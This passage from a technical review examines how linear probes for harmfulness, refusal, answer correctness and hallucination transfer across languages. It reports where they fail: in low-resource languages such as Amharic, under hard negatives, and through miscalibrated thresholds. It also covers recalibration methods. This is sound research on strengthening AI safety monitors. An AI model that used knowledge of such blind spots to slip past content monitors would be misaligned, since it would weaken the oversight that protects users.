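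The same study contains a clear case of ranking failure. Probes trained on one image-safety benchmark and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67. Yet on two of the benchmarks, probes trained and tested on the same benchmark reached 0.88 to 0.90 on unseen images. The transferred probes therefore failed to detect a signal that was present, even if part of it was a shortcut.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) combines the first and fourth measurements for probes moved between related models by dividing the transferred probe's separation d by that of the target's own probe. If the classes are round clouds of equal spread and the direction between them has turned by an angle θ, this ratio is cos θ, so a turn of 60 degrees keeps half the separation. A low ratio suggests that the direction has turned, while a ratio near 1 suggests a weak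 signal if both probes separate the classes poorly.

The study also shows that a threshold can transfer poorly even within English. In four model families, a threshold that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in one English test set flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another.

### Evidence for displacement in 23 languages

The usual explanation for unsafe answers outside English was a weak signal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models often failed to separate harmful from harmless prompts in other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* gives the same explanation for low-resource languages, where attack success correlated strongly with the loss of separation relative to English.

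Aziz and colleagues argue that the signal is often present but the model fails to act on it. They started from PolyRefuse, a dataset that Wang and colleagues made by machine-translating English prompts into 13 languages. The harmful prompts come from three collections used in safety testing, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Aziz and colleagues added nine languages and sorted all 23 by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. They classed ten languages with more than 1% as high-resource and six with less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) as low-resource.

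The tests covered Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in mid-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. The low-resource rates varied widely by model. Gemma refused 70% of harmful prompts in these languages, Llama 33% and Qwen 29%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4%.

Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from activations in the high-resource languages and scored the low-resource prompts along it. AUROC was mostly above 0.85, but the scores of harmful prompts were shifted towards the range where the models comply, as in the table's second row. Resetting the threshold worked, as expected for that pattern. With a classifier that uses ten directions instead of one, classification on Qwen improved sharply for most low-resource languages after one or two labelled examples per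 class. On harmful prompts in Indonesian and related regional languages, many of them written locally, the best classifiers with one example per class reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for Qwen, 0.90 for Gemma and 0.71 for Llama.

To test whether this could change behaviour, they used the classifier to choose, for each prompt, whether to make the model more or less likely to refuse. In the six low-resource languages, they measured selectivity, which is the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

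| Model | Unmodified | Classifier with high-resource labels only | With 32 target examples per class added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

On average, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The best competing method reached a selectivity of 33.6 with the same data. Llama gives the clearest evidence of a displaced signal. The classifier made Llama worse with its old threshold but much better after it was recalibrated with target labels, even though it used the same directions both times. For Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came before any target labels were used.

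These results depend on the choice of harmless prompts. A request for help building a weapon and a request for a recipe differ in topic, vocabulary and tone, and a probe can use any of these differences to separate them. Aziz and colleagues also tested on other collections of harmful prompts, but they kept the same kind of harmless prompts.

### The same test with harmless prompts that look harmful

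In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda changed the harmless prompts. They trained probes on English activations from Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench, one of the three collections in PolyRefuse, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca. In the hard condition, both kinds of prompt came from XSTest, a set of short English questions designed to test whether models refuse too much.

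The easy condition reproduced the high AUROC reported by Aziz and colleagues, but the hard condition did not. The table shows AUROCs for English and seven of the nine languages, and its last column gives a measure of translation quality discussed below.

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 100 |
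| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 76.6 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 67.6 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 72.0 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 68.6 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 | 61.9 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 | 55.5 |

On Qwen, the 95% interval for Amharic runs from 0.50 to 0.60, so the probe may be doing no better than guessing. The Telugu interval is wide, from 0.67 to 0.90. The small losses in better-resourced languages are consistent with Wiryadi (2026), who tested probes that detect conversations with serious consequences on test sets translated into Indonesian, without retraining. AUROC fell by about 0.01 on both models tested, much less than the 6% to 13% that the probes had already lost between synthetic training text and more natural English.

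A ceiling effect explains part of the contrast between the two conditions. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts lie six standard deviations apart in English and three apart in another language. By the formula above, AUROC falls only from almost 1 to 0.98, so easy negatives can hide a large loss of separation. But halving the separation cannot explain the Amharic result with hard negatives, because an English AUROC of 0.997 corresponds to 3.9 standard deviations, and half of that would still give 0.92.

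Balani and Panda misdescribe their data. They describe the 200 harmful prompts as XSTest's contrast set, "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which would make both classes harmless. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and the unsafe ones are the contrasts, made by small edits to the safe ones. For example, the contrast to asking how to kill a Python process is asking how to kill a person. The instructions in the *XSTest* code repository also treat every prompt whose type begins with "contrast_" as unsafe. The error is probably in the description and not in the labels, because Balani and Panda's class sizes match this division and their probe separates the classes almost perfectly in English.

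### Controls for translation and tokenisation

Bad translation could also cause these losses. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured their overlap with the originals using chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters. Lower chrF went with larger losses, but mainly because of Amharic. Without Amharic, the correlation on Qwen weakened from −0.75 to −0.46 and was no longer statistically significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal chrF scores, yet the AUROC loss on Qwen was 0.21 for Telugu, 0.04 for Arabic and 0.02 for Vietnamese.

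This control may miss the errors that matter most for XSTest, whose safe prompts often depend on a word with two meanings. If a translator translates "kill" in the Python example as a verb used only for living things, the harmless question becomes strange and possibly violent. Translating that verb back would give "kill" again, so the chrF score would be high. Native speakers would notice such errors, but the study used only automatic checks.

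Tokenisation is another possible cause. Models split words in some languages into many short pieces, which may leave a weaker signal at the last token. Qwen uses 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English prompt, and 1.1 in Mandarin. Languages that needed more tokens tended to lose more AUROC, with correlations of 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya, though only the second was significant. Hindi is an exception on Qwen, where it needs slightly more tokens than Amharic (5.3 against 5.2) but lost only 0.07. When Balani and Panda controlled for chrF, resource level still predicted the loss, with partial correlations of about 0.7 on both models. When they also controlled for tokenisation, neither tokenisation nor resource level was significant, and nine languages are too few to separate causes that overlap this much.

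The comparison between easy and hard negatives has its own confounds. The harmful prompts change along with the harmless ones, and so does the layer, because Balani and Panda chose the best English layer for each condition (13 and 23 on Qwen). Every test prompt is also a translation of a training prompt. With 450 examples and 3,584 numbers per activation, a probe can partly memorise individual prompts, which would help it more in French than in Amharic. The losses may therefore reflect how similarly the model represents a sentence and its translation, as well as how clearly it represents harm.

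Hard negatives can also defeat a probe in English. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) took probes trained on broad sets of harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on 70 pairs matched by topic and phrasing. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the matched harmless ones. The same probes raised few false alarms on XSTest, so XSTest is not an especially severe test. Balani and Panda's English AUROC stayed near 1 in part because they trained the hard-condition probe on XSTest itself.

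### How far the two results conflict

Balani and Panda's results do not contradict the main observations of Aziz and colleagues: models answer many requests that a transferred probe can separate from ordinary instructions, the scores are displaced, and a few target labels improve selective refusal. The same repair could help a filter whose harmless traffic is mostly ordinary requests.

The hard-negative result undermines the stronger claim in the other paper's title, that these failures are "Not Representation Failures", because a probe can separate weapons from recipes even when the model's representation of harm is badly weakened. Aziz and colleagues posted a revised version in October 2026 that does not cite Balani and Panda, and they do not appear to have replied elsewhere. In the revision, they make the more modest claim that a *complete* absence of harmfulness information cannot explain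 many of the failures, and they allow that scores may weaken as well as shift. Both points are compatible with the hard-negative result. The 12.7% refusal rate for harmless prompts is less secure, because it comes from ordinary instructions. In Swahili or Amharic, the classifier would probably flag far more questions like the one about the Python process.

A weak signal can still support a useful threshold, as Balani and Panda argue, so the success of the threshold reset does not refute them either. Their AUROC of 0.79 for Swahili and Telugu would allow a balanced accuracy of about 72%.

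However, Balani and Panda go too far in concluding that the representation degrades, because they trained no probes on the target languages. An AUROC of 0.56 in Amharic could mean that the signal is weak, that it lies in another direction, or that translation has made the labels wrong. Each problem calls for a different remedy. Telling them apart would require training a probe on Amharic prompts and testing it on hard negatives that native speakers had written or checked. If the new probe's AUROC reached 0.95, the signal would lie in another direction and retraining would fix the probe. If it stayed near 0.6, Balani and Panda would be right that the representation degrades.

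### African and Indian languages

Oppong and colleagues involved native speakers, and their results look worse for transfer than either of the others. Harmful prompts in their four African languages moved less than 10% as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts did, except in Swahili on Llama. They conclude that English safety training does not reliably carry over to these languages inside the model.

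That percentage is the cosine of the angle between the target and English vectors, multiplied by the ratio of the target vector's length to the English one's. Each vector runs from the average safe prompt to the average harmful one in its language. Dividing the reported percentages for literal translations by the cosines shows that the target vectors were 28% to 60% as long as the English ones. Most of the loss comes from the angle, because the vectors were generally close to perpendicular. All the cosines lay between −0.15 and 0.14, except for Swahili on Llama, at 0.46. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the direction from safe to harmful prompts has turned, and a probe trained on the target language might still work well.

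The study's design offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the turn. The safe prompts come from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of translated sentences for Twi, and instruction datasets for the other three languages. The vector from safe to harmful therefore also reflects differences in topic and format between these sources, which vary by language. The models also split Amharic into so many fragments that some of their replies contained no real words, and Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that this probably distorts the geometry.

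They also ran English-trained probes on the target prompts but reported the average confidence on harmful prompts, not AUROC. An offset can raise this average even if the probe cannot tell harmful prompts from safe ones. On Mistral, the probes gave Swahili prompts fairly high harmfulness scores even though the cosine was negative, which is what such an offset would produce.

By contrast, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found closely aligned harmfulness directions across languages in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. The study used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a closely matched harmless one, translated into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11, the harmful-minus-harmless vectors for these five languages had a cosine of about 0.90 with the English vector and about 0.95 with each other. If the activations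 in each class were spread equally in all directions, a probe trained on English would keep about 90% of the separation available to one trained on the target language.

The vectors were shorter than in English, however (22 to 25, against 37.4), and harmfulness probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. A shorter vector doesn't reduce accuracy if the spread within each class shrinks in proportion, but the lower accuracy here suggests that some signal was lost. This matches the table's last row, where the classes have moved closer together and resetting the threshold recovers only part of the loss. The layer also matters. A probe for the prompt's language was 99.6% accurate at the first layer it read and 40% accurate at layer 11 (guessing would give 17%), so the languages shared a harm direction where language was hardest to detect.

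The better transfer in Sarvam could come from its training, from the languages or from the matched prompts. Matching probably accounts for some of it, because the two prompts in each pair share a topic and format in every language.

### Why refusal probes need their own diagnosis

A harmfulness probe that passes all four measurements may still predict refusal poorly. Kompella and Mahajan found that in Sarvam, the direction separating refused from answered requests was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction in every language at layer 11, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.15. When Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen in Amharic, their recalibrated classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts. Qwen still answered many of these, amounting to more than half of all harmful prompts, even though the intervention had pushed it to refuse. Across the six low-resource languages, the classifier had missed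 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered but only 32% of those that Qwen still answered, so better thresholds would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but few of Qwen's.

Wang and colleagues showed that a refusal direction found in English also works in other languages where the model has had effective safety training. But Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found it less reliable in languages where the model is poorly aligned.

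The fourth measurement is also harder for refusal than for harmfulness, because the labels come from the model's own replies and there may be few positives. Unmodified Qwen refused 4.4% of 572 harmful test prompts in Amharic and 5.4% of 500 harmless ones, or about 25 and 27 prompts. A refusal probe trained on those replies would have about 50 positives, around half of them refusals of harmless requests. A low AUROC for this probe against the harmfulness labels would be little evidence about the activations, because the model's refusals in Amharic barely depend on whether the prompt is harmful.

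## Resetting thresholds and probabilities: uncertainty probes in new languages

An uncertainty probe, which estimates the chance that a model's answer is correct, can rank answers well in a new language but still give wrong probabilities.

By Bayes' rule, the right probability for a score s depends on two ratios:

odds that an answer with score s is correct = (frequency of s among correct answers ÷ frequency of s among wrong answers) × (share correct ÷ share wrong)

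If a model makes more mistakes in a new language but the score distribution within each class stays the same, only the second ratio changes. AUROC is unaffected, but every probability is too high. An offset also preserves AUROC but changes the first ratio.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap between mean probability p̄ and observed share correct ȳ by its number of answers, usually with ten bins:

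ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probe's probability that an answer is correct, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Better probabilities give a lower score, which also reflects how well the probe separates correct answers from wrong ones.

*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, by Paganelli and colleagues, shows the difference with an example. A model is given equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and it solves 75% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones.

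| Probability for easy and hard problems | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 |

The probe in the first row is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank. The second and third rank equally well, but the second is off by 0.25 on every problem. The first two have the same Brier score, so a study of transfer needs AUROC and ECE as well. It should compute ECE separately for each language, because probabilities that are too high in one language can cancel ones that are too low in another.

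### A French-trained probe in five other languages

Kyriakou and colleagues trained their probe on French and tested it on Spanish, English, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They chose French so that they could compare a closely related language, Spanish, with English, which dominates the training data of most models. The probe takes a weighted average of the activations from all layers and then applies a logistic regression:

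h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ,  p = σ(v·h̄ + b)

Here σ turns a score into a probability, and training sets the layer weights α_ℓ, which are positive and sum to 1. With these weights fixed, the score is linear in the activations, so a constant offset to any layer's activations shifts every score by the same amount.

The questions came from two datasets that have the same items in every language: up to 5,237 questions with short factual answers from MKQA, and 4,215 exam questions that make sense without their multiple-choice options from Global-MMLU. The probe was trained on 70% of the French examples. This table gives its AUROC at the last token of the answer, with the difference from a probe trained on the target language in brackets.

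| Test language | Qwen3 8B, MKQA | Qwen3 8B, Global-MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, MKQA | Llama 3.1 8B, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | 0.82 (−0.01) | 0.74 (−0.03) | 0.77 (−0.04) | 0.78 (0.00) |
| English | 0.70 (−0.08) | 0.72 (−0.04) | 0.76 (−0.02) | 0.75 (−0.02) |
| Polish | 0.73 (−0.09) | 0.75 (−0.04) | 0.74 (−0.05) | 0.77 (+0.01) |
| Russian | 0.80 (+0.01) | 0.72 (−0.08) | 0.78 (−0.05) | 0.73 (−0.06) |
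| Japanese | 0.64 (−0.23) | 0.72 (−0.07) | 0.77 (−0.03) | 0.72 (−0.01) |

Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking gets worse with linguistic distance. The average loss is 0.02 for Spanish, about 0.04 for English, Polish and Russian, and nearly 0.09 for Japanese. However, the Japanese figure depends heavily on Qwen's result on MKQA, and the other three Japanese losses average 0.04. The signal was still present in the Qwen failure, where a target-trained probe reached 0.87 and a difference-of-means probe built from French answers reached 0.83.

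The middle layers contributed most to transfer. Removing some later layers improved transfer, probably because the probe had learned French-specific features there.

Calibration followed a different pattern. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy and then the French-trained probe's ECE.

| Test language | Qwen3 8B, MKQA | Qwen3 8B, Global-MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, MKQA | Llama 3.1 8B, Global-MMLU |
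|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18%, 0.12 | 27%, 0.16 | 27%, 0.11 | 24%, 0.15 |
| Spanish | 18%, 0.20 | 26%, 0.21 | 24%, 0.54 | 24%, 0.12 |
| English | 26%, 0.22 | 40%, 0.24 | 38%, 0.16 | 35%, 0.17 |
| Polish | 16%, 0.24 | 23%, 0.27 | 26%, 0.15 | 19%, 0.36 |
| Russian | 13%, 0.16 | 22%, 0.42 | 17%, 0.11 | 19%, 0.35 |
| Japanese | 12%, 0.16 | 22%, 0.31 | 14%, 0.49 | 17%, 0.29 |

Kyriakou and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the six languages as the source and concluded that calibration transfers best when the model is about equally accurate in the source and the target. Some of their results fit this well. For Llama on MKQA, the ECE of a probe trained on English exceeded that of a target-trained probe by 0.12 in French, 0.41 in Russian and 0.58 in Japanese, and the model's accuracy fell in the same order.

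The French-trained probes do not show the same pattern. Across the 20 transfers in the table, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the extra ECE relative to a target-trained probe is about 0.05. The differences in accuracy are also too small to explain the largest errors. Llama answered 27% of the MKQA questions correctly in French and 24% in Spanish. By Bayes' rule, that change alone would multiply the odds by 0.85, which moves any probability by at most 0.04, but the ECE rose by 0.43.

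The Spanish scores must therefore have shifted or changed in spread, even though the probe's ranking performance was only 0.04 below that of a target-trained probe. With so few correct answers, an ECE of 0.54 also means that most of the error came from probabilities that were too high. Kyriakou and colleagues standardised every language with the French averages, which leaves any offset in place. Because accuracy was nearly the same in French and Spanish, they could reasonably have tried using the Spanish average instead, with little risk of mistaking a change in prevalence for an offset.

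Reading the probe at the last token of the question made transfer better calibrated, although the probe usually ranks worse there. For Llama's Spanish answers on MKQA, this lowered ECE from 0.54 to 0.20 but also lowered AUROC from 0.77 to 0.64.

### English-trained probes on mathematics problems

Paganelli and colleagues studied probes that predict success before the model starts to answer. They translated 3,000 competition mathematics problems from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Italian, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Eight model configurations answered each version five times. A linear regression then predicted the share of correct answers from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

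Success rates differed much more between languages than in the French study. Qwen3 4B solved 71.6% of the test problems in English, 61.3% in French and 14.5% in Swahili. The table averages the results over the eight configurations and the nine languages other than English.

| Training labels | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 English problems | 0.697 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 210 problems in each of ten languages | 0.724 | 0.154 | 0.038 |
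| 2,100 problems in the target language | 0.746 | 0.149 | 0.032 |

The English-trained probe's AUROC was only 0.049 lower than the target-trained probe's, but its ECE was about three times as high. Spreading the same number of labelled problems over ten languages recovered more than half of the lost AUROC and removed about nine tenths of the extra calibration error. Both AUROC and ECE improved in all eight configurations.

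Calibration probably improved because activations encode which language a prompt is in. A linear probe trained on several languages can therefore score Swahili prompts lower than French ones, in effect learning an offset for each language. An offset cannot explain the gain in AUROC, because the study measured AUROC within each language. Training on several languages must also have changed how the probes ranked problems in the same language.

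Paganelli and colleagues also tried to correct the English-trained probes without retraining them. They used a separate probe on Qwen3 4B's activations to predict the success of each of the eight configurations. A new slope and intercept lowered the average ECE from 0.128 to 0.084, compared with 0.040 for probes trained on all ten languages. For Qwen3.5 4B, the correction made ECE slightly worse.

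The comparison puts recalibration at an unnecessary disadvantage because each probe got one slope and one intercept for all nine languages. The probe for a model that solves 14.5% of problems in one language and 63% in another probably needs a different intercept in each. The study did not test separate corrections for each language.

Even the shared correction helped when the researchers used the predicted probabilities to choose which model should answer each problem. At the setting that performed best on validation data, recalibration raised the share of test problems solved from 80.8% to 85.0%. The probes trained on ten languages reached 86.6%, slightly above the 85.9% from always using the strongest model, and cut the estimated cost by 13%.

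### Hallucination detectors in Arabic and Hinglish

A hallucination is a false or unsupported answer that sounds plausible. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained hallucination detectors on six models and transferred the detectors between languages and datasets. They used 772 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, in English and Arabic, and 827 questions from HalluScore, an Arabic dataset that also covers culture, religion and mathematics. The test sets had 193 and 206 questions, respectively.

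Their detector is a small neural network. Its inputs describe how the activations and attention patterns change from layer to layer and how confident the model was in each token, rather than the activations themselves. The averages over the six models are as follows.

| Training set | Test set | AUROC | AUROC when trained on the test set's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.63 | 0.75 |
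| TruthfulQA, Arabic | TruthfulQA, English | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | HalluScore | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, English | HalluScore | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, English | 0.59 | 0.72 |

On average, changing only the language reduced performance more than changing the questions within Arabic, but results varied widely between models. From English to Arabic, AUROC was 0.78 for Phi-4-mini and 0.43 for SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues had already transformed each input separately in each language to follow a standard normal distribution. This correction does more than match the inputs' averages, but it did not restore the ranking.

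In the third row, Phi-4-mini's AUROC on HalluScore rose from 0.57 to 0.72 when the training data came from Arabic TruthfulQA instead of HalluScore, but this is not good evidence that transfer improves detection. The HalluScore-trained detector had an F1 score of 0.978 in all six runs, which is the score it would get if it flagged every answer and only nine answers in the test set were correct. An AUROC based on so few correct answers is very uncertain.

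A fixed threshold also caused problems. For Qwen2.5 on HalluScore, the detector trained on Arabic TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.76 of the detector trained on HalluScore. But at a threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 0.34, compared with 0.84 for the HalluScore detector, so most of the lost performance could come from the threshold.

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested linear probes on Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. Three models each answered 2,242 Hindi, 1,190 English and 2,242 Hinglish questions from a supplied passage. On Hinglish, English-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.939, and Hindi-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.939 to 0.991. On average, the English-trained probes scored 0.034 lower than probes trained on Hinglish, and the Hindi-trained probes scored 0.010 higher.

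Those figures probably overstate how well the signal transfers. Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some words in the Hindi ones with English translations, so the probe had already been trained on a Hindi version of every question and passage. Some models also gave very few correct answers. Mistral's best result, 0.991, is based on at most 22 Hinglish answers that the study counted as correct.

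The labels are also a problem because they depend on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A correct answer in English would share few words with a Hindi reference, so the probe might partly detect the language of the answer. Singh reports no calibration measure, but Llama's share of correct answers fell from 86.4% in English to 24.4% in Hinglish. Probabilities fitted to the English rate would be far too high in Hinglish, even if the probe ranked the answers well.

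### An intercept correction for a fall in accuracy

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly in the source language and 20% in the target. Its probe gives each answer a probability of being correct, either 0.7 or 0.1, and both values are calibrated in the source language. Of 1,000 source answers, 500 receive 0.7, of which 350 are correct, and 500 receive 0.1, of which 50 are correct.

The correction assumes label shift, which means that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. In the source, 87.5% of correct answers and 25% of wrong answers score 0.7. If 200 of 1,000 target answers are correct, 175 of the correct answers and 200 of the 800 wrong ones score 0.7. An answer with that score therefore has a probability of 175/375, or 0.47, of being correct. For the lower score, the probability is 25/625, or 0.04.

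The same values follow from multiplying the odds by the change in the odds of a correct answer:

(0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.40/0.60) = 0.375

The correction adds ln 0.375 = −0.98 to the probe's intercept b. It leaves AUROC at 0.81, lowers ECE from 0.125 to 0, and lowers the Brier score from 0.140 to 0.117.

Mean alignment would move the scores in the opposite direction. It treats the change in prevalence as an offset, so it would add 0.38 to each score. The two probabilities would become 0.77 and 0.14, and ECE would rise to 0.18.

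The label-shift assumption can be checked without labels, because under it the share of answers scoring 0.7 should fall from 50% to 37.5%. If the share stays at 50% while accuracy halves, the model is making more mistakes that the scores do not reflect. In that case, if the odds of a correct answer have fallen by the same factor at both scores, the intercept should change by −1.37, which gives probabilities of 0.37 and 0.03. With labelled target answers, it is safer to fit the intercept directly, so that the average probability equals the observed accuracy.

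The formula also needs the prevalence implied by the probe's training, which may differ from the source accuracy. Kyriakou and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight, as did Singh. Fully balancing the classes makes a logistic regression produce probabilities as if half the answers were correct, so the correction for a target accuracy of 20% would be ln 0.25 = −1.39. Part of the calibration error in the French study probably comes from this weighting, since it affects French as well.

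If the true accuracy is 20%, an estimate from 100 random labeled target answers has a standard error of four percentage points. The intercept then has a standard error of 0.25, and a change of one standard error moves the corrected probability from 0.47 to about 0.41 or 0.53. Black-box label-shift estimation can replace these labels only if the label-shift assumption holds.

### Five repairs and the labels they need

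The label counts below are rough guides for each target language.

| Repair | What it can correct | Effect on ranking within the language | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Yes/no decisions | None | A few dozen from balanced classes, or several hundred for a guaranteed error limit |
| New intercept | Odds that are wrong by one factor | None | About 100 |
| New slope and intercept | Probabilities that are also too extreme or too cautious | None if the slope is positive | A few hundred |
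| Isotonic regression | Any error that preserves the order of scores | Creates ties | About 2,000 |
| Retraining | A probe that reads the wrong direction | Can improve or worsen it | Hundreds to thousands |

The number of labels needed to set a threshold depends on what the threshold must guarantee. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied three commercial classifiers on 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages. They set a threshold for each language so that at most 5% of the accepted answers in a labelled sample were wrong. On new requests, the error rate exceeded 5% in more than half of the trials with 83 labels and in about half with 500. Extra labels helped little because the method picks a threshold that puts the sample's error rate right at the 5% limit.

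A stricter method accepts a threshold only if a statistical test gives 90% confidence that its error is below 5%. With 300 labels, it found one in 63%, 55% and 11% of trials for the three classifiers.

Resetting the threshold also does not improve a weak ranking. With thresholds fitted separately to the same 5% limit, the classifiers' acceptance rates were still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the other languages on average. Good calibration did not make acceptance rates equal either. For one classifier, ECE in every language was within 1.8 points of its English value, but a shared threshold of 0.9 accepted 59% of English requests and 27% of Javanese ones.

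Fitting a **slope and intercept**, often called Platt scaling, replaces the score s with a + c·s. A slope c below 1 brings extreme probabilities closer to 0.5. This helps when a probe has thousands of weights and few training examples, because such a probe tends to be overconfident on new text. For the same reason, a new intercept alone is usually not enough for medical models fitted to small samples, according to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*. In the worked example, 100 labels would give the slope a standard error of about 0.24, and 400 labels would halve it.

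Kyriakou and colleagues suggest temperature scaling, which changes only the slope, as one possible fix. It cannot move a probability from above 0.5 to below it, so it would not correct Llama's Spanish scores if an offset has pushed them too high. Paganelli and colleagues ruled out negative slopes in advance, which would reverse the ranking.

**Isotonic regression** fits a set of steps that never decrease as the score rises (*Labels in Extremes*, 2024). Answers on the same step get the same probability, so the method can create ties in the ranking but cannot reverse the order. In tests on boosted decision trees, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) found that Platt scaling gave better probabilities than isotonic regression when there were fewer than about 2,000 labelled cases. Isotonic regression can also assign a probability of exactly 0 to an answer that turns out to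 be correct (*Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity*, 2015).

The figure of 2,000 is not a universal rule. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found that isotonic regression worked better than Platt scaling with only tens of labels and very rare positives. But its goal was to estimate a classifier's overall performance, not to give reliable probabilities for single answers.

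The French-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.64 on Qwen's Japanese answers, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on Japanese. Only retraining could have closed most of that gap, but retraining on too few labels can make the ranking worse. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* compared ways to update the score for later survey years. Refitting the whole model to 250 new labels lowered AUROC by about 0.04, because a typical sample contained only 19 to 27 positive cases. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* likewise found that refitting never beat recalibration and often needed much more data to match it.

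These medical models have far fewer weights than a probe on a language model, so retraining a probe from scratch on 250 labels is even riskier. Pooling labels across languages reduces the number needed from each. In the mathematics study, probes trained on 210 labelled problems from each of ten languages came within 0.022 AUROC of probes trained on 2,100 problems from the target language alone.

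## Matching covariances and rotating the activations

Mean alignment can't change the order of a probe's scores within one language, so it doesn't help when the direction that separates the classes has rotated or when irrelevant variation along another direction has grown. Two other linear corrections can change the order. Covariance alignment matches the spread and correlations of the target activations to those of the source, and needs only unlabelled text in both languages. Rotation alignment rotates the target activations to bring each one close to its source partner, which requires pairs of texts with the same meaning.

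### CORAL step by step

The standard form of covariance alignment is CORAL, short for correlation alignment. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, developed it for recognising objects in photographs and judging the sentiment of reviews. It works with the covariance matrix C, a square table that records how much each pair of coordinates varies together, with each coordinate's own variance on the diagonal. To carry a target activation h over to the source:

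1. Estimate the two covariance matrices, C_S and C_T, and regularise them by adding a constant λ to every diagonal entry, so that both have an inverse.
2. Centre the activation by subtracting the target average μ_T.
3. Whiten it by multiplying by C_T^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the target covariance. Whitened activations have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations.
4. Recolour it by multiplying by C_S^(1/2), which brings in the spread and correlations of the source, and add the source average μ_S.

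In one line,

h′ = C_S^(1/2) C_T^(−1/2) (h − μ_T) + μ_S

Sun and colleagues work in the opposite direction, giving the source data the target's covariance and then training a new classifier on the result. In their experiments this worked better than moving the target to the source, perhaps because the classifier then learns from the target's structure as well as the source labels. A probe with fixed weights needs the direction shown here, from target to source.

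Nobody has to transform the texts one by one, because the whole correction folds into the probe. The corrected score is w′·h + b′, where

w′ = C_T^(−1/2) C_S^(1/2) w and b′ = b + w·μ_S − w′·μ_T

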